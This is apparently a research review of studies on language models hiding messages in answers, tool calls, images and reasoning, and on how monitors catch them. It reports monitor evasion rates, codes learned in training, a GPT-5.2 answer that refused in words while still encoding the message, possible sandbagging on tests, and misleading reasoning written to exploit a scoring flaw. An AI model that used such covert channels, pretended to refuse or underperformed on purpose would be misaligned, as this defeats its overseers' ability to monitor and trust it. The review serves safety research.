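Success rates can also overstate how well the receiver decodes the text. To test this, Tailor and colleagues edited answers to change what they encoded, then gave them to Gemini again. When they replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. When they changed a single character, it returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases, the edited phrase in four and something else in ten.

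The examples look like spelling correction. Gemini returned "media molds us" for an answer that encoded "meeia molds us", and "pecan trash" for "pcean trash". But when "virtual care here" was changed to "virtual case here", which is also English, Gemini correctly returned the changed version. "tolar is clean" was an exception, which Gemini returned as written. The experiment also doesn't show whether the size of the edit or the plausibility of the result made the difference.

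A sender's mistake does not lower the success rate if the receiver repairs it. Under the two codes that used the first letters of sentences, receivers recovered 294 phrases from answers in which at least one letter was not where the code required it. Such repairs work when the payload is an English phrase, but the receiver has nothing to repair a password or an account number with, and one wrong character makes it useless. The tests with phrases therefore probably overstate how well the same models could send such secrets.

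A phrase also contains less information than its length suggests. The phrase "serene lakes" takes 96 bits in the binary code, but the researchers drew their messages from a list of 412 phrases, and picking one of 412 conveys at most 8.7 bits. The receiver did not have the list, but it knew to look for one to four words of at most 20 characters, which rules out most strings of letters.

The results also overstate how well models hid the messages. Three of the six codes turn text into strings of digits or jumbled characters, and models often put the string straight into the answer. These strings made up 1,524 of the 3,331 encodings (46%) that the first version of the program confirmed. In most answers, such a string is closer to cryptography than to steganography. It might be harder to notice in a tool call, where identifiers and web addresses often contain jumbled characters, but the study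 did not test that.

In a further experiment, Tailor and colleagues tested six models on eight codes. Llama3.1-8B, a small open model, got 9.3% of its messages through, but nearly three-quarters of those appeared in the answer in plain words. The recovery rate alone therefore overstates the model's ability to hide messages.

### What a monitor made of the answers

Karpov designed a monitor score for the counting test but published no evasion rates, so it is unclear how many of the successful answers would have looked suspicious. Tailor and colleagues published monitor scores. They gave a monitor model the request and the answer, but not the code or the phrase, and had it rate the answer's oddness from 0 to 10. They then compared the scores of answers that held a message with those of ordinary answers to the same requests. A monitor that could not tell them apart would score the answer with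 the message higher in half of the comparisons.

For Gemini's messages in word lengths, the monitor did so 98% of the time. The reason is the awkward wording. One answer, which hides one bit in every word, begins "That old union was soon made the first league set out then". When Gemini used the two halves of the alphabet instead, still at one bit per word, the figure fell to 72%. The two groups of answers came from partly different requests, so the form of the code may not account for the whole difference.

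The models did far better with small payloads. In the larger experiment, one code hid four bits in four choices between near-synonyms, such as "likely" and "probably". Gemini encoded all 400 messages correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 99% of them. The monitor usually found these answers less suspicious than ordinary ones, giving the answer with the hidden message the higher suspicion score in only about 28% of comparisons for either model. The ordinary answers in this experiment were not replies to the same requests, which may partly explain this odd result. Still, four bits is close to what a choice among natural phrasings of a search query could carry, and the models were most reliable and least conspicuous at this kind of hiding. However, they had a whole answer in which to place the four words, and a query may have room for only one or two such choices.

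### Refusals and half-hearted attempts

A low score can also mean that the model refused to try. GPT-5.2 refused about 55% of the time in Karpov's counting test. The older GPT-4.1 outscored the whole GPT-5 series, which refused more often because safety training had made those models less willing. The scores therefore don't show how well the newer models would have arranged first letters without that training.

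In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 said that it would not help and then partly did. One answer, about eating sushi with chicken, began "I can not help with hidden encoding instructions", but the first letters of its third to eighth sentences stood for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Six such letters in a row would appear by chance in far fewer than one in a million answers. A developer who relied on the stated refusal would have counted this response as safe.

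Models that do try may still fall short of what they could do, because the prompt or the settings hold them back. Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation, and several results suggest that it was weak in these tests:

- Karpov switched off the models' private reasoning wherever the software allowed, so they had to plan the code while writing. Tailor and colleagues let their models reason first. Gemini 3.5 Flash then put every letter in place in 374 of 400 answers under the simplest first-letter code, with phrases such as "eco chic wear", which needs eleven sentences. Opus 4.5 had managed an exact match about half the time with eight.
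- When the code used only every other sentence, GPT-5.4-mini's fully correct answers fell from 210 to 17 out of 400. In 337 cases its answer was simply too short to hold the phrase. The researchers had set it to low reasoning effort.
- As a receiver, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 5 of 72 messages with the original instructions and 57 with an explanation of where to look.

The Gemini and Opus tests used different models, codes and payloads, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap is due to reasoning. The comparison still weakens Karpov's conclusion that monitoring for steganography "is not yet required for LLM agents", because that conclusion is based on models that had to work without their reasoning, and a small model with reasoning has since done much better on a similar task. Reasoning can also make the hidden message easier to detect, since a monitor that can read the reasoning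 will probably see the model choosing its first letters. The monitor in the second study saw only the finished answer.

### What developers have tested on newer models

Neither study covers the most capable models of late 2026, and neither includes Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.1. The most capable Anthropic model in the first was Opus 4.5, and the second used only small models. Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but most of those tests measure something different.

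Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a check for hidden content in the model's reasoning. Anthropic took the base model, before any later training, and trained two versions of it on 9,000 maths transcripts. One version learned from reasoning written by an earlier stage of Mythos Preview, and the other learned from an older model's paraphrases of that reasoning. The two versions scored almost the same. If the original wording had contained a useful code, the paraphrases would have destroyed most of it, and the second version should have scored worse.

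This is good evidence that the model did not rely on encoded reasoning to solve maths problems, but it doesn't show whether the model could hide a message if asked. The check would also miss a message meant for an outside reader, because losing that message would not lower the maths score. The transcripts contained no tool use.

In its separate risk assessment of the model, Anthropic concludes only that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning, the model is probably not doing long, step-by-step work on it. A short code might not need such work. Anthropic also discloses a training error that gave the scoring software access to the model's reasoning in 8% of training episodes. This could have rewarded the model for reasoning that looked good, and Anthropic does not know whether it had a significant effect.

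Anthropic also acknowledges in the assessment that it did not fine-tune Mythos Preview for its tests of secret-keeping, in which an agent tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. It cannot rule out that the model underperformed on purpose, because the model could probably tell that it was being tested. A version trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse than the main model, so refusals are unlikely to have lowered the main model's score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already warned in its review of Anthropic's risk report on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also recommended deeper study of obfuscated reasoning.

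By September the emphasis had shifted to how well models can control their reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, measures how well the model can do this when told to, for instance by keeping a certain word out of its reasoning while it answers a hard question. The card has no section on encoded content. Mythos 5.1 controlled its reasoning better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is harder to monitor. A model with this skill might keep a plan to hide something out of its reasoning, where a monitor would look for it.

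The same card shows how much a score can depend on the prompt. In a test where agents had to complete a harmful side task unnoticed on real Linux machines, an automated search for better prompts markedly raised the success rates of Mythos 5.1 and all but one of the other models. Mythos 5.1 reached about 22% with its extended reasoning switched off. Neither of the two studies of hidden messages describes a comparable search, so their scores may be well below what the same models could reach.

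In another test in the card, Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, in 1% of cases. A sender would need this kind of control to ask for Fahrenheit exactly as often as an honest model does, and so leave no statistical trace. When the prompt supplied random characters or a procedure for producing randomness, the models sometimes took the action, though Mythos 5.1 did so less than 1% of the time. When Mythos 5.1 had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts, and neither did the other models Anthropic tested this way.

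## Tests of agents that use tools or must agree on a code

In a direct test of hidden messages in tool calls, researchers would give a model a payload and an ordinary task, then let it write search queries, code or API parameters. A monitor would read every call, and the researchers would count the payloads that reached a receiver unnoticed. No published study seems to report such a count. The closest studies test a related channel such as an agent's memory, use a script instead of a model, or have someone other than the model choose how to encode the message.

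*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* is the closest in design to a test of this question. Its monitor measures how varied the arguments of tool calls are. In one planned environment, agents from different companies review code together. They can run tests, search the web and post comments, and some of them secretly try to pass each other a few bits per round. But Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, who wrote the paper, marks every number in the results as a placeholder until real measurements are made, so there is no evidence yet that the monitor works. Ghanem also argues that an API can reduce how much agents can hide by putting every argument into a standard form.

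### What the nearest experiments measured

An agent's memory is a store of notes that it keeps from one session to the next. Writing a note resembles making a tool call, since the model composes text that other software then processes. In *StegoMemory*, Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026) tested whether models could hide a secret in such notes. They gave a model an ordinary task, such as recording a user's preferences, and told it to hide a made-up secret in its response by one of seven methods. The agent's memory software processed the response and stored the result. In a later session, a harmless question triggered the note's retrieval, and a decoder built for that method tried to read the secret. They ran 14,000 trials on 13 models.

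| Outcome | Share of all trials |
|---|---|
| The response held the secret, correctly hidden | 41.2% |
| The stored note still held it | 29.8% |
| The decoder recovered it at least approximately | 25.4% |
| The decoder recovered it exactly | 20.1% |
| Exact recovery, and the response passed both a task check and a safety check | 14.4% |

Some of the secrets were imitation API keys. A receiver can't repair those by guessing the way Gemini repaired misspelled phrases, so exact recovery in a fifth of trials is a fairly strong result. After encoding, the largest loss came when the memory software processed the response. Most tool calls have no such step; a search engine, for example, receives the query as the model wrote it. But a note, like a written answer, is probably an easier place to hide something than a query. The encoding rate is also uncertain, because Mukhopadhyay and Nair give the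 average share of correctly hidden secrets as 41.2% in the table but 56.0% elsewhere.

The 14.4% figure is weak evidence about monitors. The task check was designed to assess only the visible request and response, and the safety check tested whether the response looked acceptable. Neither was meant to find hidden messages, and a monitor built to do so might catch many of them. For example, one of the seven methods swaps letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, which a short program can detect.

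The 13 models, which include Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Mistral Large 2, are now old. Opus 4 and Mistral Large 2 both succeeded in 48% of trials but failed for different reasons. Opus 4 refused in 42% of trials and got the encoding wrong in 10%, while Mistral refused in 7% and got it wrong in 45%. When they didn't refuse, Opus 4 succeeded about 83% of the time and Mistral about 52%. An average over all trials therefore understates what a capable and willing model could do.

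*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tests a filter for the messages that agents send out. Scripts hid random bits in the messages, and other scripts tried to read them after filtering. With no filter, a script could read nearly every bit hidden in the choice between synonyms. At its default settings, the filter erased the bits hidden by five methods, including one that used the order of fields in structured data, the form that tool-call arguments usually take. Bits hidden by four other methods, including synonym choice, got through in full, although the filter flagged them every time. With every stage of the filter switched on, nothing got through.

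But no model acted as the sender. The scripts used only encodings that Metere had thought of, and he had designed the filter with those in mind. His figures show that these channels can carry information, but they don't show whether a model could use them or how the filter would handle an encoding that a model invented.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tests whether a website can infer which of four subtasks a visiting agent is working on from its requests alone. In the simplest version, the page offers four links, each useful for one subtask, and the agent reveals two bits by opening the one it needs. Other versions use the number, order or timing of requests. The agent hides nothing and needn't know that there is a code, so this is a leak and not steganography by the model. A monitor would see only sensible browsing. Most senders have to agree on a code with the receiver, which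 is difficult, but here the website sets the code by itself.

### Agreeing on a scheme without talking

In most tests of deliberate hiding, researchers choose a code and give it to both sides. Two agents in a deployed system would have to agree on one themselves, and a monitor might notice if they discussed it. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in a small number of runs that agents with tools can implement published schemes for undetectable steganography. They then asked whether two agents would choose the same scheme without contact.

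This is a coordination game, like that of two people who have to meet in a strange city but have not agreed on a place. They do best to go wherever seems most obvious. Rippin and colleagues wanted to know whether any scheme is similarly obvious to language models. They asked each of several Anthropic models for 100 separate plans in each of eight conditions. The conditions differed in whether the prompt required an undetectable scheme, whether it gave the agents a shared secret key or access to public keys, and whether it told each agent what its partner had been told. Instances of Claude Opus 4.6 then sorted the plans by scheme and settings, and judged whether each plan would work if a partner copied it exactly.

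The coordination index is the chance that two plans drawn from the sample make the same choice. If *n* agents make a plan and *m*ₐ of them choose option *a*, then

CI = Σ *m*ₐ(*m*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Suppose ten agents each make one plan. Six choose scheme A, three choose B and one chooses C. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one plan and then another. In 6 × 5 = 30 of them both plans use A, and in 3 × 2 = 6 both use B. The plan that uses C has no match. The index is (30 + 6)/90, or 0.4.

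The receiver usually needs the same settings as well as the same scheme. To measure complete agreement, Rippin and colleagues multiplied the index for each scheme by the index for each of its settings, then added up the results for all schemes. In the example, scheme A contributes 30/90, or 0.33, before settings are counted. If agents who use it agree on three settings with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its contribution falls to 0.03. If no two plans agree on one of the settings, it falls to zero.

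No model had a complete agreement score above zero in any condition that required an undetectable scheme, usually because no two plans matched on one particular setting. The models often agreed on the broad type of scheme and on many of the settings, and the more capable ones generally agreed more. Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, agreed more often than its size would suggest, perhaps because it has fewer schemes to choose from. When detectable schemes were allowed, there was some complete agreement, mainly for the strongest model, but it was rare even for that model.

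Rippin and colleagues warn that zeros from samples of this size are not conclusive. Suppose only ten workable plans use a scheme, and one of its settings has 50 equally likely values. Two agents would choose the same value one time in fifty, but all ten plans would have different values about 38% of the time, which would make the score zero. The problem is worse for undetectable schemes because the score counts only workable plans, and far fewer of the plans with those schemes were workable.

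Multiplying the settings together could also make agreement look rarer than it is. The method treats each setting as a separate choice, but two agents that remember the same worked example would match on all of its settings at once. The agents in this part had no tools. With web access, both might find and copy the same code, and Rippin and colleagues expect that this would raise the scores significantly. A real receiver with a log of messages also doesn't have to be right at the first attempt, because it can try one setting after another until something readable comes out.

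The most important limitation for tool calls is that, in the experiments where agents built working schemes, the researchers assumed a monitor that saw the agents' outputs but not their tool use or working files. An agent could therefore write and test its code unseen. A monitor that reads tool calls would see that code, because the code is itself an argument. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to a channel made of tool calls, and Rippin and colleagues recommend monitoring tool use as the most effective defence. This defence may not be complete, since an Opus 4.6 monitor failed to detect an agent's work when they told the agent to conceal it inside a larger codebase.

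### Learning a code from experience

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models could develop a code just by working on a task together repeatedly. Their main experiment simulates the response to a security incident. The sender works for a security provider and the receiver for a customer, and both have the same public report. In each round, one of four network connections is malicious, and only the sender knows which. The sender summarizes the report under instructions to keep the connection's identity confidential and to include only what the report supports. The receiver reads the summary and blocks one connection. Both then learn whether it was the malicious one, and the team scores if it was.

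The researchers gave the models no code and no chance to agree on one. A monitor checked every summary before delivery, with instructions to block unsupported content and anything that looked like disclosure, including coded messages. It saw the report and the summary but none of the earlier rounds. Five models took turns as the sender, in ten games of 60 rounds each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the receiver and the monitor throughout. After the last round, the researchers tested each pair on 16 more cases.

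| Sender | Summaries delivered | Correct connection blocked | Same, with the receiver's history removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Sol as sender, the receiver was almost always right, so each summary carried nearly two bits. A second copy of Sol that read the same summaries without the earlier rounds did no better than chance, so a reader needed experience of the sender to decode the wording. When the researchers replaced a summary with one written for a different finding, the receiver followed the replacement in all 160 cases.

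The monitor passed all 320 final summaries by Sol and Terra, but a later review found that only 228 kept to the report and did not spell out the answer in initial letters. A stricter monitor would have blocked the other 92. The main result doesn't depend on them, because on the 228 clean summaries the receiver was right 220 times with its history and 63 times without it.

Opus's average combines three games that established a channel with seven that did not. In one of the three, the receiver identified 13 of 16 findings even without its history, so Opus must have used a code that a stranger could work out. Most of Luna's summaries passed the monitor, but the receiver learned nothing from them. Sonnet scored below chance because the monitor blocked 90% of its summaries, and each blocked summary counts as a failure. (Sonnet's figure without history is higher than its delivery rate, so that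 control apparently included blocked summaries.) These scores don't show whether Sonnet was unable to hide the finding or wasn't trying to.

The sender in this experiment had slightly more help than one bit of feedback, because it also saw which connection the receiver had blocked. In a simpler experiment without that information or a monitor, the sender chose among four ready-made summaries, and pairs of Sol agents still reached 95% after 24 rounds. Six of the nine pairings that Dineen and colleagues tested did better than chance. The receiver's ability mattered as well as the sender's. Sol could learn to read Sonnet's choices, but when they swapped roles, Sonnet made the same guess on every final check.

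Much of the improvement depended on feedback. Pairs whose feedback stopped after eight rounds stayed at about the same accuracy, while pairs that kept getting it finished about 29 percentage points higher. Once a pair in the security experiment had learned its code, the receiver got 95.6% of Sol's final cases right with a memory of only the last eight rounds.

Sometimes the models agreed on a code before exchanging any messages. Asked to match four values with four descriptions of the weather, senders and receivers independently put them in the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. A new receiver read every message correctly in the first round if the sender used that order, and got every one wrong if the researchers had assigned the descriptions to conflict with it. Feedback corrected the mistake by the eighth round. Rippin's models had no similarly obvious choice among undetectable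 schemes. Agreement was easier here because there were only 24 ways to pair four values with four messages, and because the partners could correct early mistakes.

Nobody told these senders to hide a message. Their instructions forbade disclosure, but the team scored only when the receiver acted on what the sender knew, so following the confidentiality rule made it harder for the team to score. The experiment is therefore more informative about propensity than one whose prompt asks for steganography. It doesn't show that the models set out to deceive the monitor, because a sender that repeated whatever wording had worked before could arrive at a code without planning one.

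The summaries were messages between agents, not tool calls, but in many systems the difference is small. When one agent calls another as a tool, the argument is a message, and the result may show whether the other agent did the right thing. Such a pair would have everything that the models in this experiment used. A model that sends queries to a search company would lack that feedback, because the company sees the queries but the model never learns how the company interpreted them. Another program may also rewrite an argument before it arrives. In the experiment, rewriting cut the accuracy of an established code to 45% but did not stop new pairs from learning one.

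An operator who keeps the log and knows what each secret was might also be able to learn the code, but a monitor that reads one message at a time could not. In the experiment with ready-made summaries, Dineen and colleagues matched the sender's final choices with the true values and used the result to decode messages from the fourth round. This was more accurate than the receiver's decoding at the time.

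### A code that needs no agreement

Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026), in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, tested a sender and receiver with no shared history, key or agreed method. They asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide each of 50 short messages in a picture, using a method of its choice. Fable draws by writing SVG, a text format that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. A new session of Fable then got a screenshot of each picture, without the SVG code, and had to work out whether it held a message and what the message was.

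In *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*, an article for the news site Gizmodo, Dellinger (2026) reported that Fable recovered 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. The difference of five could easily be chance. Both models were looking for a message and could use Python to analyse the picture.

The receivers' task was easier because Fable was predictable. It used the same basic method, in which the height of an object stands for a letter, in 33 of the 50 pictures, and 23 of them showed the same kind of scene. The two sessions also had less to match in advance than the plans in Rippin's study, which had to agree on every setting. A receiver could try one reading after another until the letters formed English words, although it couldn't recognize a random password this way.

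But these messages were poorly hidden. Astra knew nothing that a monitor wouldn't know, so a monitor that looked for messages in these pictures could probably have read most of them. It is less clear whether a monitor would look without being told to. Dellinger mentions a user who had to give both models quite leading prompts before they found the message in the published example. The scores also don't show how often a model would report a message in a picture that contains none, which an operator would need to know before using the model as a monitor.

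Sol and its partner developed a code that a newcomer could not read, but they needed dozens of rounds to do it. Fable's code worked at once, but the monitor had the same chance of decoding it as the receiver.

The pictures could hold far more than a search query. The published example hides 40 characters, which would be about 190 bits if each could be any letter or a space, although an English sentence of that length contains much less information. An agent that draws a picture or a chart through a tool sends the drawing code as an argument, and the code contains many numbers that an honest model could have set differently. A monitor of tool calls would read that code as well as the picture. In the published example, the heights all fall on an evenly spaced scale, which may be easier to notice in a list of numbers than in a picture of a night sky.

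## Models trained to hide messages

A prompt can draw only on skills that a model already has, but training can add new ones because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Studies that train models to hide messages therefore show what researchers can make a model do, but they are not evidence that any released model hides messages.

### Codes learned from examples

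*StegoBench*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, covers 18 published schemes for hiding messages in text. The researchers trained models to use these schemes through supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples). Some schemes swap one word for another, while others change the syntax of sentences, the structure of the text or the statistical pattern of the words.

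The models learned word-swapping schemes best. They got 0.7% to 3.2% of the hidden bits wrong with the Chang & Clark scheme and 0.2% to 1.7% with the Shirali scheme, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors are independent, a 33-bit phone number would arrive intact 34% to 79% of the time with Chang & Clark and 57% to 94% with Shirali. Schemes that required control over structure or statistics were far less reliable, and several that generate their own cover text collapsed during training.

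Training succeeded when the encoding was a local choice between tokens, probably because a model writes one token at a time. A model that hides a bit by choosing "likely" or "probably" needs to know only the next bit and which word stands for it. Hiding a bit in the order of its sentences requires it to plan a later sentence before writing an earlier one. Matching a statistical pattern requires it to control its own probabilities, which models do badly. Search queries consist of local word choices, but each query offers only a few.

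Small and mid-sized models often matched larger ones on the schemes that models could learn, so an operator shouldn't assume that a small model can't hide messages.

### Passing a message and thinking in code

In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) compared how easily models learn two tasks. The first is hiding values given in the prompt. The second is reasoning within the hidden text, where each hidden value depends on the one before. They trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying examples to copy. The model had to encode the values in the formatting of its answers to short reasoning questions. Its reward was higher for accurate encoding and lower if a monitor, GPT-5-mini, found the answer suspicious.

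The model learned to hide supplied values almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. When it also had to compute the values, its accuracy was still 69% after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. It got the first value right but was near chance from the third onward. Schulz and colleagues think the model worked out the first few values internally and then merely wrote them down. With supervised fine-tuning, several models learned to both compute and hide values, but they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did to hide supplied values. Other models did not learn the harder skill within the researchers' budget.

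The knapsack problem was an exception. In this task, the model has to find the best set of items to pack, and it tries several combinations before choosing one. Which combinations it tries first doesn't affect the answer, so those choices can carry hidden values. Here the same model computed in code with 100% accuracy after about twenty steps. Schulz and colleagues warn that records of agents at work are full of similarly arbitrary choices, such as variable names.

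As in the prompted tests, a model that leaks a client's name through a tool call needs only the easier skill.

### 1.8 bits per token

The highest rate comes from a model that researchers built as a target for monitoring studies. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* describes a network trained to approximate the minimum entropy coupling without the separate program that earlier work used. The model hides random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token, so each secret takes about 71 tokens, or a short paragraph.

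The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen text with a hidden message a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen text without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier that saw only features of the text reached 0.62, while one that saw the model's internal output scores reached 1.00. Paraphrasing the text destroyed the message.

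An AUC of 0.62 is low for a single text, but an operator may have many texts from the same sender. If the classifier's scores roughly follow a bell curve and the texts are independent, averaging the scores of 20 texts would raise the AUC to about 0.91.

The rate of 1.8 bits per token also overstates what a receiver gets. Even without paraphrasing, 12.8% of the bits came out wrong, or about 16 in a 128-bit secret. The sender would have to use some of the space for redundancy to correct them. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, independent errors at this rate leave at most 0.45 reliable bits for each bit sent, or about 0.8 per token. A ten-token query would then carry at most about 8 bits.

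Even that assumes the model has enough plausible tokens to choose from when it writes the query. The rate of 1.8 bits per token is about seven times the 0.26-bit ceiling implied by the lowest branching factor that Yang and colleagues reported. A model trained this way would have to hide less in a predictable query or risk making the query look unusual.

The researchers also released a version that picks out a secret in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and sends it without further help. This version is a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it. It shows that one set of weights can both pick out the secret and encode it.

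### Codes that nobody taught

In all these studies, the researchers wanted the model to hide something. A model could also learn to hide information as a side effect of training for something else, which would be more worrying.

Early attempts to train models to hide messages failed. *Some negative steganography results* describes two experiments that took a couple of days. In the first, GPT-2 wrote film reviews and earned a reward if a classifier could tell from the review whether the prompt had said "red" or "blue". The classifier never did better than chance. In the second, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to signal whether a user was over 40. It learned to do so with obvious hints, which let the classifier get more than 70% right, but the model failed when the researchers ruled those hints out. The researchers considered this weak evidence and predicted that better training would succeed. According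 to a note added to the post in 2024, Mathew and colleagues had since got positive results on similar setups, with codes that seem "very human understandable".

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models for correct answers and penalised them for using certain words in their written reasoning (*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*). No prompt suggested that the models use a code.

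In the first task, a model with three billion parameters multiplied two numbers. When the researchers penalised the asterisk, it wrote "times". When they banned "times" and several other expressions, it switched to a raised dot. They then banned about 70 symbols and synonyms, and it used a Unicode character that looks almost exactly like an asterisk.

In the second task, the model was told which side of a coin was up and whether each later flip landed on the same side as the last. It then had to name the final side. The researchers penalised "Heads", "Tails" and their shortened forms, which left no convenient synonym. In one successful run, the model wrote R for heads and L for tails. Other runs produced S and D, or P and D.

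To check whether the model was using the letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning for it. Accuracy over 320 problems fell from 98% to 56% when they always entered R for the first flip, and to 55% when they always entered L. When they entered the same text without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98%. A fixed letter is right about half the time by chance, so a model that relied on it would be expected to score near 50%.

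In the final version of the experiment, the model found a working code in only one training run in three, despite extensive tuning. It learned faster and more reliably when the researchers suggested a code, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The main difficulty seems to have been discovering a code, since a model can't be rewarded for something it never tries.

In the third task, a model with seven billion parameters answered questions about what characters in a story believed and was penalized for using certain names. It began to use nicknames, initials and other substitutes, and did the same for names that had never appeared in training. The prompt also influenced how it disguised names. An early version asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model started writing the characters' names in lower case, which the filter didn't catch.

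### Hidden messages or slanted wording?

Karpov, who ran the test with first letters, objects that most such results are not steganography. He calls R and L "ciphered reasoning" because anyone can see the letters and only their meaning is unclear. Schulz and colleagues likewise classify the result as encoded but not concealed. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if the monitor misses it and the model needs it. Their monitor was a program that searched for forbidden strings.

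Both sides describe the experiment correctly, but they disagree about whom the message has to be hidden from. The letters got past a word filter, but a person who read "Flip 3: L" would see at once that L stood for something. Many safeguards on tool calls could be as simple as that filter. If an operator blocks a list of client names, a query that uses a client's nickname gets through, though a human reader would probably wonder who it meant.

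Karpov suggests asking the model what its symbols mean, and guesses that it would answer "right" and "left". In the experiment, the symbols meant heads and tails, so that answer would alert a monitor to a code but give the wrong meaning.

His objection is stronger for two other kinds of case. In an experiment on loan applications, a model trained to evade a monitor learned to discuss English applicants in a more negative or questioning way, which Karpov calls dog-whistling. The bias is in the ordinary meaning of the words, so a careful reader can find it without a code. A query's slanted tone could give a receiver a bit of information in the same way, but the monitor could read the tone too.

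The other case is a false explanation. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard maths problems in which any negative number earned full marks. The model also earned a reward for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. It learned to write working that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the scoring flaw. The working left out the real reason for the answer and contained no message to decode. They also found that reasoning can become misleading without any pressure on it, so a misleading explanation is weak evidence that a model has learned a code.

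### Could training on tool use do the same?

Training changes how models write queries. The clearest example is in *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018), which describes a model that rewrote quiz questions before passing them to a separate question-answering system. The model was trained with a reward that depended only on the answers that came back. Before training, it turned a clue about the count who influenced Gandhi into "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards it wrote "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" The trained model started 99.8% of its questions with "What is name", repeated important words and invented forms such as "densey", which the other system could still use.

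These queries show that rewarding results can pull an argument away from ordinary language and towards whatever the receiving software responds to, although they were visibly odd and hid nothing. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found a similar effect in reasoning. They trained three small models on school maths, rewarding only the final answer. Two of the models had to learn something new, and other models were worse at following their reasoning than that of versions trained on worked examples. The third could already solve many of the problems, and its reasoning hardly drifted.

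Sullivan and Koller also prove that this kind of reward puts no limit on drift, but their measure of drift can grow without limit even if the language stays clear. It compares the model's probabilities with those of human writers, so a model that always gave the same plain English answer would count as having drifted infinitely far. Their experiments are better evidence of a practical risk. Separate runs of the two drifting models also became less legible to each other, so two separately trained models might not share any code that arose this way.

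Developers now apply such pressure directly to queries. *SmartSearch* (2026) rewards the quality of each intermediate search query, and *QREF* (2026) rewards rewritten queries for finding evidence that the originals missed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes methods that fit a model's queries to the biases of a particular search engine. None of these rewards requires the model to hide anything.

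*MosaicLeaks* (2026) comes closer to the combination that produced codes in Skaf's experiments. It studies research agents that can reveal a company's private information through their web queries. Training for task performance alone made the leaks worse, while adding a reward for privacy reduced them without hurting performance. The improvement seems unlikely to come from agents finding wordings that the judge missed, because the trend held when Claude Opus 4.7 served as an independent judge. No published study seems to have looked specifically for codes in tool-call arguments after training of this kind.

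The substitutes a model learns probably depend a great deal on the receiver. A public search engine isn't trained on the model's private code, so replacing a company's name with R would return useless results and lose the reward. A nickname or a description would still work, so training pressure on search queries should favour substitutes that outsiders can understand.

Arbitrary codes are more plausible when the model itself reads the argument later, as it does with notes or code it writes during a long task. One of Schulz's experiments resembles this situation. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was rewarded only for the final answer to the hidden problem, but it began to record its working in its choice of knapsack combinations and reached 100% accuracy by step 30. The smaller model stayed at chance. However, the prompt had described the code, and most of Skaf's coin-flip runs failed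 to find one without such help.

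## What agents reveal or pass on without being asked to hide it

An agent can reveal a secret in its search queries just by searching for what it needs to know, without encoding the secret or being prompted or trained to leak it. These accidental leaks show how much an outsider can learn from ordinary queries. A monitor would also have to tell deliberate messages apart from them.

### Three searches and a growth figure

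*MosaicLeaks* measures accidental leaks with 1,001 research tasks. Each task is a chain of questions, and the agent needs the answer to one question to look up the next. In 790 of the chains, some answers are in a company's private documents (which are synthetic) and others are on the public web. Nearly all the other chains use private documents alone. A language model plays an observer that sees the agent's web queries in order, as a search provider would, but not the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its final answer.

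In one example, the private documents show that online traffic at a company named Lee's Market grew by 15% in 2020. The agent first makes two queries about that growth, which reveal the question but not the answer. Its third query belongs to the next question in the chain, which uses the 15% figure to find something unrelated, such as the year in which Instagram's content share was 15%. None of the three queries contains the fact that Lee's Market's traffic grew by 15%, but an observer who reads them in order can guess that the number in the third answers the question behind the first two.

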